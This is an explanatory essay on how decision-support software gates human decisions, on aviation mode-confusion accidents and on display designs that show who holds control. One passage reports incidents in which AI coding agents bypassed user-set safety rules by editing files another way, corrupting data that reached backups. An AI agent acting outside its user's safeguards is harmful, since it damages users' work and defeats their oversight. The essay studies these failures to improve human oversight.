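# Human override and clarity of control authority in AI decision support systems

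## What does it mean for an AI system to recommend a decision and then gate it?

A decision support system is software that helps a person decide by giving a score, a warning or a recommendation. Doctors, loan officers and judges all use such systems. Some systems also control whether a decision other than the one they recommended can go ahead. They may hold an order, block a loan or require a written reason. The person using the system, the operator, then needs to know whether and how they can override its output, and who makes the final decision if they can't. The affected person (the patient, borrower or defendant whom the decision is about) has at least as much at stake, but usually has less chance of finding this out.

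### One prescription, four states

Suppose a hospital doctor is treating an 80-kilogram patient for a blood clot. The prescribing software reads the patient's weight and the latest kidney test on record and suggests 80 milligrams of a blood thinner once a day, a reduced schedule for people whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. But that test is two days old. The patient's kidneys have recovered since, and the new result has not reached the record, so the doctor changes the order to twice a day and presses "sign". The hospital's software settings determine what happens next.

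| State | What follows when the doctor signs | Who can make the twice-daily order take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The order goes straight to the ward. | The doctor |
| Warning | A message about kidney function appears; the doctor dismisses it and the order goes through. | The doctor, with one more click |
| Reason required | The order waits until the doctor enters a reason. | The doctor, once there is something in the box |
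| Refusal | The order waits until a pharmacist releases it. | The pharmacist; the doctor can only ask |

The once-a-day suggestion is the recommendation. The gate comes just after signing, when the system can hold, block or release the order regardless of what the doctor wants. In an override, the doctor sets the suggestion aside so that their own choice takes effect. A soft stop is a warning or hold that the operator can pass, sometimes after giving a reason, so the table has two. The refusal is a hard stop, which the operator cannot pass alone.

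Even under the refusal, the doctor keeps some power. If they accept the software's recommendation and sign for once a day, the order goes out immediately without a pharmacist's review. The doctor can therefore act alone when agreeing with the software but needs a second person to disagree with it. A hospital could truthfully tell the patient that a human makes the final decision in all four states, which suggests that this statement is not very informative.

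The silent state is ambiguous because the doctor's screen looks the same whether the software checked the dose and found nothing wrong or had no kidney result to check. Pressing the same button also has four different effects depending on the state, which makes each state a mode. Mode confusion (believing the system is in one mode when it is in another) and the automation surprises that follow are best known from airliner cockpits.

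Hospitals don't use these terms consistently. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, defines a hard stop much as above. The user may be able to continue, but only after a substantial step such as consulting a pharmacist or a specialist. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study of how prescribers and administrators dealt with a state law, a hard stop is any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, so a demand for a reason also counts. One administrator in the study described putting "alerts" in the records "so they cannot prescribe for more than that", which sounds like a block. The review's narrower definition is more useful for questions of control, because only that kind of stop gives someone other than the user the final decision.

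### How advice can decide

The doctor can still prescribe what they want in every state except refusal. Most people would call the software advisory in those states, though it may still determine most prescriptions.

Defaults do this without any visible gate. Some of the North Carolina record systems opened an opioid order with the quantity already filled in, typically enough for 3, 5 or 7 days. No message appeared and the order was not held, so a prescriber in a hurry could sign for a quantity that somebody else had chosen.

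Ranking and filtering happen before the operator has anything to approve. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, co-founder of the company Innovative Solutions, describes how this works in offices. A recruiter approves a shortlist, or a credit officer approves a loan, after software has already summarised the evidence, ranked the options and dropped some of them. Bader offers an opinion and no data on how often this changes a decision, but the mechanism is plausible. It limits what an override can do, because a recruiter cannot overrule the rejection of an applicant who never appeared on the screen.

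Disagreeing with the system also takes more effort than agreeing. The doctor can accept 80 milligrams once a day by pressing one button, but to order it twice a day they must type an explanation, which stays in the record next to their name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may hold back from an override because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on specialised data. If they accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for it.

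The EDPS's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. This is weaker evidence of deference than it seems, because the officers' judgments and the tool's ratings may have matched simply because both were sensibly based on the same criminal record. Deference would show up in cases where the tool was wrong, which a high rate of agreement does not identify.

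The EDPS stops short of calling recommendation systems automated decision-makers, a category the law defines in its own terms. It instead proposes a presumption that, where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should oversee the system as if it ran on its own. That seems about right. It is fair to object that doctors also take advice from colleagues and textbooks, and nobody concludes that the textbook made the decision. But a system that recommends and gates a decision also fills in the order form and requires a written explanation from doctors who disagree.

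### Authority, ability, responsibility and control

"Who is in charge?" runs several questions together. Research on highly automated driving separates four of them.

- Authority is what somebody is allowed to do.
- Ability is having the means to do it: skill, but also time, tools and information.
- Control is actually steering the outcome, by noticing what is going on, choosing a response and acting.
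- Responsibility is partly a duty that somebody assigns beforehand and partly the blame or credit that lands afterwards.

Ability, authority, control and responsibility can be divided differently between two parties, as with a horse and its rider. The horse is stronger and faster, but the rider has the authority. When the rider loosens the reins, the horse takes over much of the moment-to-moment control, while the rider keeps most of the responsibility.

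The same research proposes the consistency rule responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability. No one should be held responsible for decisions they lack the authority to make, or be given authority over decisions they lack the ability to handle. Gated decision support can break this rule in many ways.

Responsibility without ability is the most familiar case. The doctor's name is on the prescription, but the software does not show which kidney test it used, and the doctor has only ten seconds per order on the ward round. Responsibility without authority arises under the hard stop if the patient's clot grows while the order waits for a pharmacist, and the inquiry then asks the doctor why treatment was late. Something close to this happened in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.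 According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

A person can have authority without the ability to use it well. A night pharmacist, for example, may be allowed to release any order in the hospital but have never seen the patient and have no way to reach the doctor. Designers sometimes accept this mismatch knowingly. Engineers on a European automated-driving project let drivers override emergency manoeuvres that happened too fast for human reactions, because the law at the time required that a driver always be able to override. Software can also have control without responsibility, as when its suggestions determine nearly every dose on a ward but the manual assigns all responsibility to the prescriber.

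Ability and authority are also separate for software. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, treats autonomy as authority and grades each system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. A system that picks its own diagnostic queries is more capable than one that follows a script, but if it can only read data, it still can't change anything. A crude controller with permission to run one pre-approved repair has more authority, despite being far less capable. By the same logic, improving the dosing model doesn't settle who should make the final decision on the dose.

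The doctor in the example cannot turn the refusal into a warning, because a hospital committee or the vendor has authority over which doses trigger which state. If the software can switch states by its own rules, for example after detecting a high-risk patient, it shares that authority and needs to announce each switch in a way the doctor will notice.

### Levels of automation

The usual scale for grading how much a machine decides has ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published it in 2000, building on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank.

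1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts.
2. It sets out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if they ask.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
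10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters more than any other for human override, because it reverses what happens when the human does nothing. If a doctor is in surgery, asleep or behind on messages, the order does not go through at level 5 but does at level 6.

Let *p* be the chance that the person looks in time, and *d* the chance that, having looked, they recognise a wrong suggestion. If the system needs approval, a wrong suggestion takes effect only when the person looks and misses the mistake, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). If the person has a veto, it takes effect unless they look and catch the mistake, so the probability is 1 − *pd*. With invented values of 0.7 for *p* and 0.8 for *d*, wrong suggestions take effect 14% of the time under required approval and 44% of the time under the veto, even though the person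 is equally attentive in both cases. However, required approval also leaves 30% of correct suggestions waiting for someone who has not looked, while the veto leaves none waiting. The choice therefore depends on whether a wrong action or a missing one does more harm. For emergency braking, a veto, or even less human control than that, may well be right.

These calculations overstate the benefit of required approval in one respect, because they hold *d* fixed. People who must approve hundreds of routine items may stop reading them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades AI agents by the role left to the user, lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at its "approver" level. Agents at that level ask for approval only in some situations, such as failures or high-risk steps, so another open question is how to detect a consequential action that the user did not specify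 in advance. Any action the detection rule misses goes ahead without approval. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) similarly distinguish a checkpoint, which always pauses the work at a fixed step, from an escalation, where the system pauses only when its own assessment calls for it. A rule that every order for a certain drug goes to a pharmacist is a checkpoint. If the software refers only the orders it scores as doubtful, that is an escalation, and the pharmacist's authority over an order depends on its score.

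Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, surveyed 448 software developers at Microsoft and coded 1,535 of their written answers on a five-level scale of how much autonomy they would give AI. In 74% of the answers, the most the developer would accept was AI work that takes effect only after explicit approval. Of the rest, more accepted full automation (16% of all answers) than AI that acts unless the developer vetoes it (10%). Developers were also more willing to give up required approval on mentally demanding tasks (the odds rose by about 20% for each standard deviation of demand), though those may be the tasks where they have the least attention left for a veto. These are stated preferences at one company that is keen on AI, and doctors or judges could well answer differently.

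*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a clinical trial of 562 patients with advanced cancer whom an algorithm had identified from their health records. In one group, the system placed a default order for a palliative care consultation, and clinicians had to give a justification to opt out. Consultations took place for 44% of these patients, compared with 8% under usual care, and the share receiving systemic cancer treatment near the end of life was 6%, compared with 16%. The trial shows that a default order combined with a required justification can substantially change what clinicians do while they keep the right to refuse, though more than half of the patients with a default order still had no consultation. It cannot isolate the effect of moving from approval to veto, because it compared the default with usual care rather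 than with an order awaiting a signature, and because clinicians also had to justify opting out.

A single scale leaves out a lot, as its creators knew. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level. The prescribing software gathers and analyses information almost entirely on its own, suggests an action at level 4, and sends nothing without a signature. Its mistake about the kidneys arose in the gathering stage, where the doctor had nothing to approve.

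Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" blurs the difference between being informed and being in control, and hides whether a machine acts unless someone stops it or waits until someone tells it to act. A doctor who receives a copy of every order is in the loop in the same sense as an office worker copied on an email thread about a decision that others will make.

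The ten levels also grade only how far a machine may act and what say the person keeps. None describes a gate, where a person acts and the machine holds a veto. Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, cover this case by doubling the scale to twenty types of authority, ten with a human decision-maker and ten with an AI one. In either half, the other party may advise, approve, veto or observe. The prescribing software then needs two entries, one as adviser on the dose and one as holder of a veto over the doctor's order. The scheme allows for only two parties, so it has no place for the pharmacist who can lift that veto.

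We also can't tell from the level whether anyone can undo the result. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. For them, a draft entry is easy to withdraw, but a final submission or a payment is not. The doctor can cancel the blood thinner while the order is in the pharmacy queue. But if the software sends its own once-daily suggestion to the ward after thirty minutes and the nurse gives the injection a minute later, a doctor who opens the message at minute forty can change only the next dose.

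## How did trained pilots lose track of who was in control?

Airline pilots have long worked with software that both advises and acts, and they still lose track of it despite training in simulators. An airliner's autoflight system combines an autopilot, automatic throttles and a flight management computer. It has about 25 modes on a typical jet, according to a Boeing paper cited in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). The active mode determines what the system controls, what target it pursues and what the pilot's own inputs do.

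Mode awareness is the ability to keep track of the active mode and anticipate what the system will do next. Pilots can lose it through mode confusion, or by identifying the mode correctly but misunderstanding what it does.

### How an automation surprise develops

Before a crash at Bangalore, India, in 1990, the pilot selected a lower altitude, which would normally change nothing until they also pulled the altitude knob. But the aircraft had come within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, and the system had automatically switched into a phase for levelling off. During that phase, selecting a lower altitude is enough to start a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot maintains speed by lowering the nose. The aircraft sank too fast, and the crew discovered why only ten seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace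 Application*, infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or to check the display for one.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe the general pattern. A mistaken input, or a mode change that the system makes by its own rules, opens a gap between what the crew thinks the system is doing and what it is actually doing. Crews rarely spot this gap on the displays. They usually discover it when the aircraft flies through an altitude where it should have levelled off, or passes the point where it should have started down, and by then there may be little time to recover. The risk is greatest when three factors converge:

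- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the crew.
- The crew's mental model of how the automation works has gaps.
- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

The display shows the active mode as a short text code, but this feedback is weak. On the displays that Boeing studied, a green box briefly surrounds the code when it changes, but pilots miss 30–40% of these changes, according to research that Rosenkrans cites. In a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers changed the vertical mode without any command from the pilots. The display showed every change as usual, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path.

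Much the same happens in ordinary flying. In 2007, the captain of a Boeing 737 reported that the system had dropped out of the mode that steers to a chosen heading after the aircraft hit another plane's wake. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller intervened, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen flew the aircraft in regular service and averaged about 1,000 hours of experience with computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilots did. The researchers designed the flight around situations that rarely arise in normal service, and questioned the pilots during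 quiet moments.

In one of their probes, headed "Who is in charge?", the pilots had to explain just before takeoff how they would abort it at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. Below 64 knots, the system drives the throttles towards takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again. At 64 knots and above, the pilot can set them by hand. A pilot who aborts at 40 knots therefore also has to disconnect the automatic throttles.

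Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection step. They said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines' thrust and brake. When the researchers asked directly about disconnecting, three pilots realised they had missed it, and two were unsure but said they would hold the throttles back by hand just in case. Of the four who had disconnected straight away, one thought it was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. So only three of the 20 pilots knew both what to do and why.

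The pilots were answering a question and did not have to stop a moving aircraft. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by force. Sarter and Woods doubt that they would have, because a pilot who does not expect the throttles to move has little reason to keep hold of them. Time pressure does not explain the pilots' answers either, since they gave them before the aircraft was rolling and the researchers had told them that they did not need to answer quickly.

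Later in the flight, the aircraft was following the radio beams that guide it down to the runway. The researchers asked the pilots how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller told them to change heading and altitude to avoid another aircraft. Three methods work: pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors (the on-screen steering cues), or retuning a radio. Three pilots knew all three methods, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, such as pressing the approach button again, which six pilots suggested. A pilot might not have time to try the wrong method first when another aircraft is closing in.

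The same pilots were good at routine work, and fewer than six had any difficulty with tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. But competence in routine flying can hide gaps in knowledge from the pilots themselves. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." When the signal that guides the descent failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although its markers had vanished from the display they were looking at. The prescribing software in the silent state poses a similar problem, because a doctor has to notice that a check did not happen.

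Experience helps with some of this. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and then forgot to activate a mode that would act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience seems to help less with understanding the system. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed 178 questionnaires in which airline pilots explained why a correctly working system had surprised its crew. Neither rank nor flying hours predicted who did well. For an aircraft that overshot the runway's guidance beam after a sharp turn, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. For one that missed its altitude limits during a computer-planned descent, 21% did. In a scenario close to the Bangalore crash, where a new altitude arrives while the system is levelling off, 49% did.

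### China Airlines 140

On the night of 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, in good weather. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally tripped the go lever, a switch below the throttle handles that makes the system abandon the landing and climb. Both pilots still wanted to land. About 100 seconds later the aircraft crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

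The large stabiliser on the tail sets the aircraft's overall balance, and the smaller elevators hinged behind it follow the pilot's control wheel. The timings below come from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account.

| Seconds after the lever | What happened | What the crew could tell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust rises and go-around mode comes on. | The display changes. Within five seconds the captain tells the first officer what has happened. |
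| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which adopt go-around mode. | The display still shows go-around. |
| About 16 to 34 | The first officer pushes the nose down with the elevators; the autopilot moves the stabiliser to its nose-up limit. | The control wheel is heavy. No warning sounds. |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots. The stabiliser stays at its limit. | The first officer says that they still cannot push the nose down. |
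| 52 | An automatic stall protection adds thrust, which raises the nose. | The throttles move forward by themselves. |
| 58 | The captain takes over. | The wheel resists strongly. |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and applies full thrust. | The nose rises steeply. The aircraft then stalls. |

The crew could see that the aircraft was in go-around mode, and the captain reminded the first officer twice that it was still on, but neither pilot managed to turn it off. On this aircraft, the button for landing mode does not cancel go-around mode. The pilots first had to select other modes for direction and height, and the commission thinks they probably used only the landing button.

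The pilots could not easily see the stabiliser's position. According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash, the indicators and trim wheels were outside the view of a pilot looking ahead and hard to read in a dark cockpit. A sound normally played when a pilot moved the stabiliser with the trim switches, but the system suppressed it while the autopilot was on.

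In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the control wheel disconnected the autopilot. In landing and go-around modes, the same push moved the elevators, but the autopilot stayed connected and kept controlling the stabiliser. As the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot moved the stabiliser to bring it back up. For a while the two roughly cancelled out and the aircraft descended, which hid the conflict. The stabiliser has about three times the elevators' area, so it eventually overcame them.

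The first officer had only a partial override. Airbus provided it to protect pilots against a malfunctioning autopilot, and the operating manual warned that using it could unbalance the aircraft. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found the manual hard to understand. It suggested that the captain, who had flown Boeing 747s, may have believed that a pilot could always override the autopilot by hand. According to the FAA, the designers assumed that crews would not keep pushing against an engaged autopilot.

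Crews had already lost track of who was in control in serious incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard on the control column in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended" rather than "mandatory", so China Airlines decided to wait until the flight computers needed repair, and none went in for repair before the crash. In a letter in August 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board judged that either an automatic disconnection or an alert that the stabiliser was moving would probably have prevented the accident (NTSB (1994)).

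### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months: Lion Air 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019. Both crews struggled against MCAS, software that moves the stabiliser nose-down so that the aircraft handles like the previous model of 737. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, a paper by Barshi, Degani and colleagues at NASA and elsewhere, concentrates on the Lion Air crew, who did not know that MCAS existed.

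The crew's confusion began before MCAS activated. A sensor on the left side of the aircraft was giving false readings, and at takeoff the captain's control column began to shake, the standard stall warning. The crew then saw messages that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed, and had to work out which side was correct. When they retracted the wing flaps, as crews normally do after takeoff, they unknowingly armed MCAS, which relied on the same faulty sensor and began to push the nose down.

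When the electric motor that moves the stabiliser is pushing the nose down, pulling back on the column normally stops it. A switch at the base of the column does this, in case the autopilot fails and drives the stabiliser to an extreme. But MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling back, so Boeing's design disables the switch whenever MCAS is active. Pulling back therefore stops the stabiliser if the autopilot is moving it, but not if MCAS is. Pilots may not know which system is moving the stabiliser, so they can't predict whether pulling will help. Barshi and colleagues class this as a mode error, even though the system was entirely predictable to its designers.

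The captain could interrupt MCAS and move the stabiliser back with a thumb switch on the column, but MCAS then started again. After it had activated 21 times, the captain handed control to the first officer without mentioning these repeated corrections. The first officer did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the water. Leaving the flaps extended would have kept MCAS off. The crew extended them again for a time but had no way of knowing why that helped.

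Barshi and colleagues write that the Ethiopian crew "supposedly" knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training on how to disable it. They still could not recover the aircraft. If the crew did have that knowledge and training, telling the Lion Air crew that MCAS existed might not have been enough to prevent that crash.

In both the Nagoya and Lion Air crashes, a control movement that pilots use to override automation worked in some modes and failed, wholly or partly, in others. In its 1994 letter, the NTSB had contrasted the A300 with Boeing and Douglas aircraft, and listed among their protections switches that stop the stabiliser when a pilot moves the column against it. Two decades later, MCAS disabled that protection. Airbus and Boeing have taken different positions on whether pilots should always have final authority, but under either approach pilots need to know whether they have it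 before they rely on it.

### Pilot error or a failure of the joint system?

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission named twelve factors in the Nagoya crash, implicating both the crew and the machine. They include the captain's poor judgement and late takeover, the missing warning, the unclear manual and the design of the go lever.

Sidney Dekker and Robert de Boer contrast two explanations of automation surprise in *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017). In the first, the cause lies in the individual's thinking. In a model by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, people trust a system too much, check it less and lose track of the situation. The remedy is to make them more resistant to complacency, chiefly through training. The second explanation treats the crew and the automation as a joint system, and a surprise as a failure of coordination within it. Pilots act on their best understanding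 of the situation until the aircraft's behavior contradicts it, and then have to form a new one. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, call this "re-framing" and find that pilots struggle with it, partly because the cues can be subtle.

De Boer and Dekker tested the explanations against a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. *Automation surprise*, by de Boer and Hurts, had reported from the same survey that pilots experience about three surprises a year on average, rarely with serious consequences. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that if excessive trust were the cause, a surprise should reduce that trust, and pilots should often need a colleague or an alarm to point out the problem. But 59% of those who described a surprise said their trust had not changed, and 89% had noticed the problem themselves. De Boer and Dekker conclude that the joint-system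 explanation fits better.

The survey is weaker evidence than this suggests. It covers only surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, so a pilot who trusted the system too much to notice anything had nothing to report. Pilots most often gave a system malfunction as the cause, in 63% of events. De Boer and Dekker attribute these events to a lack of understanding, because aviation systems are so reliable. They may be right, but much of their case depends on that interpretation.

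The simulator study is better evidence for the joint-system explanation. Because 16 of the 20 qualified pilots left out the same step, individual carelessness is an unlikely cause, and the controls, displays and training they shared are a more plausible one. Woods and Sarter point out that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. They reject both "human error" and "over-automation" as diagnoses, and say that designers could reduce the risk by simplifying the modes and improving the feedback.

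Training remains part of the answer. Mauro and colleagues think designers cannot make the automation much simpler, because flying is complex, and they want pilots to learn what each mode controls, which data it uses and what it will do next. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought routine training could achieve only so much in emergencies, when people must think under severe stress, and asked the French authorities and Airbus to review the design with that in mind. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes an accident for which no suitable training, written guidance or documentation existed.

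### From the cockpit to the office

Research on mode errors began with office software such as word processors, where people worked at their own pace and nothing changed until they pressed a key. Sarter and Woods argued that cockpits posed a harder problem because their automation also changes modes on its own. Decision support software can now do this too.

Suppose the prescribing software from the earlier example only warns about blood-thinner doses until a patient's risk score passes a threshold, then blocks them. A test result arrives overnight and raises the score. In the morning the doctor orders the twice-daily dose, dismisses what looks like the usual message and moves on to the next patient. The order is waiting for a pharmacist, but the doctor believes it has gone to the ward. All three of Woods and Sarter's factors are present: the software changed state without an instruction,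 the doctor did not know about the threshold, and the screen did little to show the difference.

The doctor has more time than the Nagoya crew, who had about 100 seconds. A delayed order may do no harm for hours, and the doctor can telephone the pharmacy. But extra time helps only people who know that something is wrong. The 16 pilots who forgot the automatic throttles were under no time pressure, and they would not have learned about the 64-knot rule by pausing longer. Slower work should therefore make mode confusion easier to recover from, but not necessarily rarer.

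Office users also get less training than pilots, who practise emergencies in simulators and return for refresher courses. A loan officer may get a short introduction and a manual, so there is little reason to expect loan officers to understand their software better than the pilots understood theirs. However, a lending system may have only four or five states, compared with the 25 modes of an airliner, so there is less to misunderstand.

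Partial overrides could easily happen in offices too. A doctor might change today's dose while the software's once-daily schedule still applies for the rest of the week. As at Nagoya, the doctor would see the change take effect and reasonably conclude that they had taken control.

There is less direct evidence outside aviation. Woods and Sarter report that studies of doctors using computer-based systems in critical care found the same patterns. But critical care resembles a cockpit in some ways, because staff watch the patient and often see the effects of a mistake quickly. None of the experiments above tested loan officers or judges, so applying the findings to them depends on the mechanism being similar.

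The biggest difference is how people find out about an error. Pilots mostly discover a mode error from the aircraft's behaviour, and they are on board when it happens. In the hospital, a nurse may ring to ask where the blood thinner is. But if a lending system wrongly refuses a good borrower, the loan officer may never hear about it. The borrower gets the loan from another bank and repays it, and the first bank's closed file looks the same as one for someone who would have defaulted. The loan officer could misunderstand the system for years without an automation surprise.

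## How can a decision-support system show who holds control?

A loan officer who misreads a lending system may never get the surprise that would correct them. The screen therefore has to show who holds control before anyone clicks. At every moment it should answer four questions:

- What state is the system in?
- What happens if nobody acts?
- Who can release or reverse the decision?
- What has just changed without a command?

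For the twice-daily blood thinner, a short message would be enough: "This order is on hold until a pharmacist releases it. The drug is not on the ward, and none will be sent before then. Night pharmacy can release the order, and you can cancel it. The warning was changed to a hold at 06:12, after a new blood test."

People often have to guess what a system's safeguards cover and what enforces them. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 publicly reported incidents involving AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands for programmers. In three incidents, a safeguard failed although the user had understood it correctly. In 17, the safeguard worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One user kept safety rules in a project folder, but the agent loaded them only when it opened a file with one particular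 tool. It edited the files another way, so the rules never loaded, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. Yan picked incidents with detailed records, so the counts don't show how common each kind of failure is.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presents fourteen design rules drawn from 120 articles and revised after comments from 21 practitioners. One rule asks for a permanently visible sign of the current mode, how the system behaves in it, and what would make it switch to another. Showing what would cause a switch is a useful addition to the four questions, because it lets the doctor see a change coming. Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that their rules still need testing in practice. Designers also need a way to check whether the mode is clear that doesn't depend on their own impression,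 because they already know the modes and will find almost any screen clear.

### Cruise control as states and transitions

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, check a device by describing its states and the events that move it from one state to another, then comparing this description with what the user can see.

Their example is an incident that happened to Degani. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, Degani set a car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, Degani pressed the gas pedal, drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. At the exit ramp, Degani lifted off the pedal to slow down for a curve into a busy intersection. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control came back on and the car surged forward. Degani lost control, but no other cars were there.

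The car and driver together have five possible states:

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | Controls the speed |
| 3 | On, with a speed in memory, but disengaged | Controls the speed |
| 4 | On and engaged, but not acting | Overrides it with the gas pedal |
| 5 | On, engaged and acting | Does nothing |

Pressing "set speed" takes the car from level 2 to level 5. The gas pedal takes it from 5 to 4, the brake takes it to 3, "resume" takes it back to 5, and switching off takes it to 1 from any level. The driver causes every change except the return from level 4 to level 5, which happens automatically when the car slows to the set speed.

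The controls in Degani's car looked the same at levels 2 and 4, and no light showed that the cruise control was engaged. If a driver lifts off the pedal at level 2, the car keeps slowing. At level 4, it slows to 40 and then the cruise control takes over. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver who understands the system perfectly cannot tell from the controls which will happen. More training in how cruise control works would therefore not have fixed the problem. The driver has to rely on memory, which Andre and Degani think a display should make unnecessary.

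The argument gives a test that fits on one line. Write *D*(*s*) for what the screen shows in state *s*, and *N*(*s*, *e*) for what happens next if event *e* occurs. Mode confusion is possible whenever two states *s* and *t* have

*D*(*s*) = *D*(*t*), but *N*(*s*, *e*) ≠ *N*(*t*, *e*) for some event *e*.

The event may be a click, but it may also be a new test result or thirty minutes of silence.

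### Testing the prescribing system

In a plausible first design for the prescribing software, a risk score that rises and falls with the patient's test results determines the state.

| State | Screen after "sign" | Doctor presses "Continue" | Nobody acts | Score passes the next limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | No message | No such button; the order has already gone | The order is on the ward | Becomes warning |
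| Warning | "Check kidney function" and a "Continue" button | The order goes to the ward | The order stays unsent | Becomes reason required |
| Reason required | The same message and button, with an empty box | The order goes to the ward once the box has text in it | The order stays unsent | Becomes refusal |
| Refusal | "Check kidney function" and a "Continue" button | The order joins the pharmacist's queue | The order stays unsent | Stays at refusal |

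A falling score moves the system back up the table, and a large jump can skip a row.

Users can tell the four states apart, except for warning and refusal. Both show the same message and the same "Continue" button, but the button commits the order in the warning state and only queues it for review in the refusal state. The doctor who dismissed the usual message in the morning, after the score had risen overnight, confused these two states.

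The obvious repair is to rename the buttons. The label becomes "Send to ward" in the warning state and "Ask pharmacist to release" in the refusal state. All four screens now differ from one another, so the design seems to pass.

The design fails again on the next screen. After either click, the doctor returns to the patient's list of orders, where both orders appear as "signed". Without further action, a nurse will give one of them and the other will wait in a queue for a pharmacist. A designer who tested only the moment of clicking would miss this problem. The list needs entries that distinguish the two orders, such as "On ward" and "Waiting for pharmacist, not on ward". With that change, the design passes on both screens.

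A display of who holds control can also fail by being out of date. Suppose a doctor opens a warning at 08:00 and then takes a phone call. At 08:03 a blood test arrives and moves the system from warning to refusal. At 08:05 the doctor presses "Send to ward" on the old screen. Sending the order would bypass the hold, and queuing it would make the button's label false. It would be better for the software to discard the click and show the new state and what changed. This delays the doctor by a few seconds, and only when the state has changed since the screen loaded.

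The test finds no confusion about control in the silent state, because signing sends the order to the ward whether or not the software had a kidney result to check. Missing data therefore need a separate notice. The test also shows only that two screens differ, and people overlook differences, as pilots do with the green box that marks a new mode. A designer has to watch doctors use the software to find out whether a tired doctor will read the new label.

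### Timeouts, handovers and moving thresholds

Suppose the software orders its own suggested once-daily dose if the doctor has not answered within 30 minutes. The message looks the same after 2 minutes as after 29, but at 29 the doctor has only one minute left to stop the order. The screen should give both the deadline and the action: "At 10:40 the software will order 80 milligrams once a day." A clock time is safer than "in 30 minutes" because the doctor may open the message late. The notice won't help a doctor who is in surgery, so it also has to go to somebody else who can act on it.

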